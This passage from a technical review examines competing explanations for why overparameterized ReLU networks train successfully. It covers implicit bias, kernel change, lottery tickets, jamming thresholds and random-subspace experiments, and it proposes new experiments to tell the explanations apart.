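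The runs in the table still used random cropping and flipping of the images. To remove this source of randomness, Geiping and colleagues generated ten altered versions of every image in advance and trained on all of them. Accuracy was 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same enlarged set.

These results show that large networks can train well without sampling noise. The study included only large networks, so noise may still help smaller ones. If so, noise would reduce the benefit of overparameterization rather than cause it.

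### When the preference prevents an exact fit

Implicit regularization can keep a wide network from fitting its training data exactly. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study training labels that follow a linear function plus random noise. A large enough network can fit the noise too. But they prove that a network of any width, trained by gradient flow from small starting weights, ends close to the ordinary least-squares fit once the number of examples N exceeds roughly d³ log d, where d is the input dimension.

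The cause is the early alignment described in the account of racing neurons. Each neuron's alignment depends on the average of yᵢxᵢ over the examples that activate it. With many examples, these averages are close to their expected values for all neurons at once, so label noise has little influence. For a linear target and symmetrically distributed inputs, the neurons can align in only two directions, along the target's weight vector or opposite to it.

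The neurons gather into two groups, and the network behaves like one with two neurons. Such a network can compute a linear function, since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, but it cannot fit the noise in individual labels.

With ten inputs, d³ log d is about 2,300. If the constant in the theorem is small enough for 10,000 examples to exceed the threshold, a network of width 10,000 without biases would not fit the data exactly, even though it would have 110,000 weights, or 11 per example. Boursier and Flammarion call the number of examples at which interpolation stops the "optimization threshold". They regard the failure to interpolate as beneficial, because the least-squares line predicts new data better than a function that follows the noise. In their earlier three-point example, where alignment acted as a "two-edged sword", the failure had no such benefit.

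This theorem is compatible with the guarantees that very wide networks fit noisy labels, because those guarantees concern the lazy regime. It is also compatible with the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues, because CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values, which makes d³ about 29 billion, far more than the 50,000 training images.

Boursier and Flammarion suggest that something similar happens in larger models. They cite reports that image generators trained to remove noise tend to memorize small training sets but not large ones, and that transformers trained on enough different regression tasks stop short of an exact fit even after very long training. Their proof covers only two-layer networks on linear data, so the mechanism in the larger models may differ.

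### New results for ReLU networks of finite width

The contribution of extra neurons is clearer in the opposite case, where there are no more examples than input dimensions. In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) study training inputs of length one that are all at right angles to each other. They prove that as the starting weights shrink to zero, training follows the stepwise pattern that Kunin and colleagues described. At each drop in the loss, one more neuron becomes active and fits all the remaining examples to which it responds.

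Dana and colleagues showed in 2025 that, with high probability, the network fits all N examples once its width is at least a constant times log N. Width matters because each example needs at least one neuron that responds to it at the start and has an output weight with the same sign as the label. A random neuron meets both conditions with probability ¼, so the probability that none of m neurons meets them for a given example is (¾)ᵐ.

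With 1,000 examples and 40 neurons, the expected number of examples without a suitable neuron is 0.01, so the success rate is about 99%. For a million examples, 64 neurons are enough for the same rate.

Two neurons are enough to represent an exact fit to any such data set, one for the positive labels and one for the negative. The other neurons help by making it likely that every example has a suitable neuron at the start of training. This supports the idea that width helps by covering the necessary directions, but only for data in which the examples do not interfere with one another.

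Town and colleagues also prove that, in the exact fit the network reaches, the squared norm of the parameters grows in proportion to √N, where N is the number of training examples. This is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. For 1,000 examples, half labeled 1 and half labeled −1, a two-neuron fit has a squared norm of about 89, whereas a fit with a separate neuron for each example would have a squared norm of 2,000.

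However, Town and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Boursier and others showing that, with high probability, training does not reach the minimum-norm solution unless the width is exponential in N. A network therefore needs far fewer neurons to reach zero loss than to find the minimum-norm solution, so an exact preference for that solution cannot explain why training succeeds at widths near log N.

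Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, find another bias of SGD that does not depend on great width. Their network learns a linear target from normally distributed inputs, and two neurons are enough for this task. They call wider networks overparameterized, but the term in this report is overspecified.

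With four or more neurons, infinitely many arrangements compute the target exactly. For example, if the target is x₁, two neurons can compute it by pointing along the target direction (1, 0) and its opposite. Four neurons can also compute x₁ with none pointing in either of those directions, if one pair points along (½, ½) and its opposite and the other along (½, −½) and its opposite. The loss is zero in both arrangements, so SGD would not move from either.

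Tsikouras and colleagues prove that SGD from small starting weights turns every neuron close to the target direction or its opposite. It also makes the error on new data arbitrarily small if the starting weights and steps are small enough and there are enough training examples. The proof requires no weight decay and covers updates on one example at a time.

The share of the output that a neuron eventually supplies is roughly proportional to (a + b)², where a is the size of its starting output weight and b is the component of its starting input weights in the direction those weights will eventually take. If two neurons on the same side both start with a = 1, but b is 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second, the first ends up supplying 2.25 times as much of the output as the second.

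The guarantee holds for a width of two as well as for larger widths, so training can succeed in this problem without extra neurons. Extra neurons allow more than one exact solution, and the starting weights determine which one SGD reaches.

Very wide networks can also end up with only a limited number of distinct neurons. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) prove this in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* for two-layer networks in the mean-field limit, where the number of neurons is infinite, trained by SGD with added random noise and weight decay. As the added noise tends to zero, the weights and biases of the hidden neurons align along finitely many directions. Neurons that share a direction act as one, so the effective width is finite.

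The bound on the effective width is 2P − 1, where P is the number of ways a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into an active and an inactive side. For ten points in general position in a plane, P is 92 and the bound is 183. The bound grows quickly with the number of inputs, so for most real data sets it is far larger than the width of any practical network. In a simulation with two inputs and 1,000 neurons, Liang and colleagues found that the neurons gathered along a few directions while the network approximately fitted its data.

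Weight decay is an explicit penalty, so this preference is only partly implicit. Sampling noise does not cause it, because the steps become infinitely small in the limit and the effect of drawing random examples averages out. The result helps explain why researchers can remove so many neurons from a trained network. The proof assumes a very wide network from the beginning, so it does not show that a network starting with the smaller number of neurons would find the same solution.

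## Experiments that separate the explanations

The competing explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes one thing about training. In the table below, explanations with the same answer in a column predict the same result.

| Explanation | How far do neurons move? | How fast do failures fall with width? | Can other neurons ruin a good subnetwork? | Does training work with frozen activation patterns? | Does training work without SGD's noise? |
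|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-linear behavior | Barely | Almost none at great width | No | Yes, at great width | Yes |
| Saddle points | Substantially | No fixed rate | Yes | No prediction | Yes |
| Lottery tickets | No prediction | Combinatorially | No | No prediction | No prediction |
| Neuron races | Substantially | As neurons cover more directions | Yes | Yes, early on | Yes |
| Boundary placement | No prediction | As more boundaries start near the data | No prediction | Yes, at great width | No prediction |
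| Helpful SGD noise | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No |

The saddle-point and race accounts match in three of the five columns, which makes them hard to tell apart. The near-linear and lottery accounts both imply that other neurons can't ruin a good subnetwork, but for different reasons. In the near-linear account, the reason is that a two-layer network's tangent kernel is a sum of one kernel per neuron. None of these kernels has a negative eigenvalue, so adding neurons at a fixed output scale cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue of the sum.

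Two columns already have fairly clear answers. Martinelli and colleagues showed that added neurons can ruin a winning ticket, and Geiping and colleagues trained a large network well without sampling noise.

### How quickly the kernel changes

If ordinary training were nearly linear, the tangent kernel would stay almost constant. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues measured how much it changes in ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020). They flatten each kernel matrix into a vector and define the distance between two kernels as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. For example, the distance between [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]] and [[1, 0], [0, 1]] is about 0.11.

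The kernel changed rapidly for two or three epochs and then slowly, at a steady rate. The activation patterns of the ReLU neurons also changed fastest at the start. Fort and colleagues saw the same pattern with a constant learning rate, so the slowdown was not just a result of lowering the learning rate late in training, as engineers usually do.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network normally for a while, replaced it with its linear approximation at that point, and trained the approximation. If the kernel hardly changed during training, the time of the switch would not matter. But switching after three or four epochs gave a third or less of the error that came from switching at the start. Switching after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs gave about the same error as normal training throughout.

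The large learning rates of normal training could account for part of this gap. To control for this, Fort and colleagues kept training the full network at a very low learning rate instead of switching to the linear approximation. The full network still did better than the linear approximation when the change came in the first few epochs, but not when it came later.

These results count against the simplest near-linear account, in which the kernel at the start explains all of training. They are compatible with the version based on the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which lets the kernel change as long as its smallest eigenvalue stays above zero. The angle between two kernels depends mostly on their large eigenvalues, so it gives little information about the smallest one.

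The network's size also limits the conclusion. A standard ResNet-20 has about 272,000 parameters, but 50,000 images with ten outputs each give 500,000 target values, so its linear approximation could not fit every arbitrary set of targets, however long it trained. Fort and colleagues report similar results for a wider residual network, but their main comparisons do not increase the width step by step. They also stopped each linear run when its test error was lowest, so its training error might have fallen further with more training.

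The rapid phase ended around when two copies of the network, trained on the same examples in different orders, began to reach the same region of solutions. This fits the race account, in which neurons settle on directions early, but also any other account in which the network soon leaves the neighborhood of its starting weights.

Researchers who widen a network without controlling its output scale can mistake the effect of scale for an effect of width. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) moved one network, VGG-11, gradually from lazy training to feature learning by adjusting its output scale.

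### Freezing activation patterns and neurons

To test whether boundaries have to move, an experimenter can record which neurons are on for each example at the start and keep that pattern fixed while training the weights. In a two-layer network without biases and with fixed output weights aⱼ, this gives

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ sⱼ(x)(vⱼ·x)

where sⱼ(x) is 1 if neuron j was on for x at the start and 0 otherwise, and vⱼ are the weights being trained. The output is linear in vⱼ, so the squared error has no bad minima.

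This frozen network is exactly the linear approximation of the original network at its starting weights, so for this kind of network, freezing the patterns amounts to lazy training. If the frozen network succeeds when very wide, that would support the near-linear and placement accounts equally.

Freezing the activation patterns of a deeper network would be more informative. The output would still depend on products of weights from different layers, so the network could learn new features even though no neuron could change which examples it responds to. If such a network fitted its data at the usual width, then fitting the data would not require neurons to change which examples they respond to. The lazy convolutional networks of Chizat and colleagues kept nearly all their patterns and fitted their data poorly, but their weights also barely moved, so the fixed patterns may not have been the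 cause.

He, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks*, trained only a share P of the neurons in each hidden layer and froze all the incoming weights of the others at their random starting values. They trained all the output weights. In a two-layer network with P = 0, no boundary can move.

In most of their experiments, which included networks of up to 15 layers, the training loss fell steeply as P rose from zero and then leveled off. For two-layer networks they also prove a bound on the approximation error that behaves in a similar way. The bound is proportional to κ^α, where α depends on the task and

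1/κ = P/κ₁ + (1 − P)/κ₀

κ₁ and κ₀ measure how poorly the trainable and frozen neurons suit the target. In one case with five inputs, α is 1.75, κ₁ is 1 and κ₀ is 68. Training 4.1% of the neurons then improves the bound 90% as much as training all of them would. If the frozen neurons suit the target better, with κ₀ at 6.8, training 4.1% brings 38% of the full improvement, by the same formula.

So a few trainable neurons can make up for many badly placed ones, as the placement account would suggest. But the bound assumes the trainable neurons are already well distributed and does not show that gradient descent would distribute them that way.

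Adding frozen neurons also lowered the training loss when the number of trainable neurons stayed the same. In a two-layer network, frozen neurons can't turn toward a useful direction or move their boundaries, so some of the benefit of width may not depend on neurons doing either. But each frozen neuron adds a trainable output weight, and in deeper networks it also adds trainable connections to the next layer. The improvement may come from these extra parameters. In deeper layers, the boundaries of frozen neurons can still move in input space because the layers before them change.

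This experiment does not count against the saddle-point explanation, because adding a neuron with fixed incoming weights can still let training lower the loss by changing only that neuron's output weight, as in the squaring example.

### Training in a random subspace

In *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, Larsen and colleagues measured how easy it is to find a good solution from a random starting point. They froze the starting weights w₀ of a network with p parameters and trained only k numbers θ, setting the weights to

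w = w₀ + Aθ

where A is a random matrix with p rows and k columns. Every weight can change, but only in k random combinations. They repeated this for many values of k and recorded the smallest at which at least 90% of runs reached a given accuracy.

This sharp threshold occurred at a small fraction of the parameter count. The networks had 25,600, 66,500 and 272,500 parameters on CIFAR-10, while the largest subspace in the experiments had 4,096 dimensions. Higher accuracy required more dimensions. Training all the parameters for 4, 8 or 16 steps before choosing the subspace reduced the number of dimensions needed for high accuracy.

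Larsen and colleagues explain the threshold geometrically. A random subspace is more likely to hit the set of good solutions if that set takes up more of the view from the starting point. For a quadratic loss with its minimum at distance R and curvature λᵢ in direction i, the number of dimensions needed to reach a loss of ε is roughly at most

Σᵢ R²/(R² + 2ε/λᵢ)

Suppose a model has 1,000 parameters, with a curvature of 1 in 100 directions and 0.0001 in the other 900, and the goal is a loss of 0.005. From a distance of 5, about 280 dimensions are enough. From a distance of 1, about 108 are enough, because the nearly flat directions then add little to the number needed. A few steps of ordinary training can therefore lower the threshold by shortening the distance.

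Where the two experiments overlapped, lottery tickets generally did no better than random subspaces with the same number of trainable parameters, except for the smallest network on CIFAR-10. This counts against the idea that success depends on one special subset of weights.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the tickets. Larsen and colleagues chose them after only two epochs of training. A ticket also sets the removed weights to zero, while a random subspace keeps every starting weight in the network, including any lucky ones. The subspace runs used a fixed number of epochs, so some of their failures may reflect slow training rather than the lack of a solution in the subspace.

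These experiments also don't show what happens when the same network becomes wider. Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, address this for teacher-student problems with two-layer ReLU networks and unlimited data. If the teacher has r neurons, the student has m, and there are d inputs, the number of dimensions at which a random subspace is certain to contain a solution lies between

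r(d − 2) + m and r(d + 1) + m

The lower bound requires at least five inputs. With d inputs, each extra student neuron adds d + 2 parameters but raises both bounds by only one. For example, with 20 inputs and a ten-neuron teacher, a ten-neuron student has 220 parameters and needs 190 to 220 dimensions, while a 20-neuron student has 440 parameters and needs only 200 to 230.

Solutions therefore take up many more dimensions of a wider student's parameter space. This supports any account in which extra neurons make solutions easier to reach, including the near-linear and saddle-point accounts. But the theorem covers only whether a solution exists in the subspace. The solution may be far from the starting point, and gradient descent may get stuck before reaching it.

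### How many parameters are enough

Researchers can also study the benefit of size by shrinking a network until it can no longer fit its data. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, compare this point to jamming in physics. As particles are added to a box, they can rearrange to avoid overlapping until they reach a critical density and lock into a solid. In the analogy, training examples are the constraints, and the network's parameters provide the freedom to satisfy them.

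One experiment trained networks on random points on a sphere with random yes-or-no labels. It used a hinge loss, which is zero for every example that the network classifies correctly by a set margin. For each number of examples N, the experiment started with a network large enough to fit all N and reduced its width until training failed.

After long training, the number of parameters in the smallest successful network was proportional to the number of training examples, N. In networks with about 8,000 parameters, the transition from success to failure came at 2.8 to 2.9 examples per parameter, or roughly 23,000 examples. Just past the transition, the number of unsatisfied examples jumped from zero to about three quarters of the number of parameters, or about 6,000.

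The threshold hardly depended on depth when the number of parameters was the same. This is evidence against versions of the placement account that rely on the number of regions, which can grow exponentially with depth, but not against versions that rely on where the boundaries are.

In *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018) found that networks needed far fewer parameters to separate odd from even MNIST digits than to fit random labels, and the gap appeared to widen as N grew. Structure in the data therefore lowers the interpolation threshold, and they caution against assuming that the threshold lies at one parameter per example.

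Geiger and colleagues also argue that bad minima disappear once a network has enough parameters. The curvature of the loss has two parts:

1. Each unsatisfied example contributes upward curvature in one direction. With u unsatisfied examples and p parameters, this leaves at least p − u directions with no upward curvature from this source.
2. The errors multiplied by the second derivatives of the outputs contribute curvature of either sign. Suppose this part curves downward in a share c of all directions.

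If (p − u) + cp is greater than p, the two sets of directions must overlap. The loss can then fall along a shared direction, so the point is not a minimum. A bad minimum therefore needs at least cp unsatisfied examples, which is impossible when p is greater than N/c.

For networks with the smooth tanh activation function, Geiger and colleagues measured c at about 0.43, which rules out bad minima above 2.3 parameters per example. For ReLU networks c is ½, but the kinks in the loss can hold a network in place along 21% to 25% of directions, which raises the limit to about four parameters per example. In the experiments, networks succeeded with roughly a tenth as many parameters per example.

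This argument addresses why new bad minima should be rare in larger networks, which the saddle-point account doesn't explain. The second part of the curvature also includes the inner Hessian that determines whether a split neuron can escape, but this argument applies to every possible bad minimum, not only those that come from a smaller network.

The argument is not a full proof, because it assumes that c does not shrink as the network grows. It also counts only parameters that affect the output, so it doesn't rule out the failure in Boursier and Flammarion's three-point example, where early alignment reduces the network to a single straight line. Geiger and colleagues also warn that a very poor starting point can leave a large network in a bad minimum.

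The argument that overparameterized networks train more easily because they have more parameters than constraints does not explain Safran and Shamir's teacher-student results. The student there has to match the teacher's output on infinitely many inputs, so it never has more parameters than constraints.

The near-linear account doesn't explain why training succeeds close to the threshold either, since its guarantees require much larger networks. Geiger and colleagues did not track individual neurons or subnetworks, so their experiments don't test the lottery and race accounts.

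Training time is the main confound. When training was short and there were many random examples, no network in the experiment fitted them all, so there was no transition to measure. The choice of optimizer also shifted the threshold slightly. Runs with a different loss, batch normalization and another initialization gave similar results, so these choices are less of a concern.

### Do wide networks follow the same course as narrow ones?

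Under standard settings, widening a network also changes how fast it learns features. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) removed this difference with the maximal update parameterization, which scales the starting weights and learning rates with width so that the hidden features change substantially during training at any width.

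The networks were trained mostly on fresh data, with few or no repeats. At first, sufficiently wide networks had the same training loss and made nearly the same predictions on individual examples. The narrower networks fell behind only later in training.

The width at which networks began to agree depended on the task:

| Task | Training | Approximate width for close agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million images) | One pass | 128 |
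| ImageNet | Four passes with altered images | 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (text), transformers | One pass | 4,000 |

The transformers' attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, also became more alike as width increased.

Vyas and colleagues averaged the outputs of many narrow networks with different starting weights. The average did better than one narrow network but worse than one wide network, so a wide network is not equivalent to an average of narrow ones.

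Their results also count against the idea that a wide network trains better because it is like many narrow ones trained in parallel, at least one of which happens to start with good weights. Changing the starting weights changed the training loss too little to be visible on the plots, so the best of many narrow runs would hardly have beaten a typical one. Luck in the starting weights therefore can't explain much of the advantage of width in these experiments, which weakens both the lottery account and the part of the race account that depends on lucky neurons. Luck may matter more in very small networks, where one missing direction can make training fail.

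To find out why narrow networks fall behind, Vyas and colleagues compared the kernels of networks of different widths, averaging each width's kernel over many random initializations. The eigenvalues were nearly the same, but in narrow networks more of the task lay along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, and those parts of the task take longer to learn.

Suppose a wide and a narrower network have kernels with the same eigenvalues, 1 and 0.1, and both start with a loss of 1. If 10% of the wide network's loss lies along the slow eigenvector, its loss after five units of time is 0.037. If 20% of the narrower network's loss does, its loss at that time is 0.074, twice as high.

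Vyas and colleagues found this pattern in small lazy networks and in the final kernels of residual networks trained on CIFAR-5m. The finding supports a modified version of the kernel explanation, in which width speeds up training by making the kernel better matched to the task. Guarantees based on the smallest eigenvalue would not capture this effect.

When the networks trained for many passes over the same 200,000 images, their training performance kept changing with width, even at the largest widths in the study, but their performance on new images converged. The training errors that differed were all close to zero, so the differences reflect how closely a network fits its data more than whether it gets stuck. Wide networks that agree on fresh data can therefore still differ in the last stages of fitting a fixed training set.

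### Separating a better start from extra dimensions

An extra neuron gives a network both a new starting direction and more ways to leave a bad minimum. An experiment to separate these effects would supply one without the other. Safran and Shamir's problem with 18 teacher neurons would suit this well, because the failure rate drops from 90% of runs with 18 student neurons to 36.9% with 19.

The experimenter could start with 18 random neurons and split one into two copies, each with half the original input weights. The output weights in this problem are all fixed at 1, so the student would still compute the same function. Each copy would receive the same gradient as the original neuron, so halving the copies' learning rate would make their combined movement match the original's. A tiny random change to one copy would then let them separate.

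This student has extra dimensions but essentially no new starting direction. If the saddle-point account is right, its failure rate should fall well below 90%. If the lottery, race or placement account is right, and extra neurons help only by providing better starting directions or boundaries, the rate should stay close to 90%. A rate between 36.9% and 90% would show how much of the benefit comes from the extra dimensions alone. Huang and colleagues ran a similar test by adding an inactive neuron to a student that was already stuck, but that does not show how often an extra neuron helps when it is present from the start of training.

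A companion test would supply new starting directions without extra dimensions. It would start with a student of 19 random neurons and separately train the 19 smaller students formed by leaving out one neuron at a time. If the strict lottery account is right, the full 19-neuron student should succeed whenever at least one of the smaller students does. If the full student often succeeded when all the smaller ones failed, success could not require a winning subnetwork of 18 neurons.

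Both tests would need thousands of starting points and enough time for slow runs to finish. The exact gradient is available in this problem, so sampling noise would not affect the results. Repeating the tests on a small set of images, with networks just below the interpolation threshold, would show whether the answer also holds for real data.
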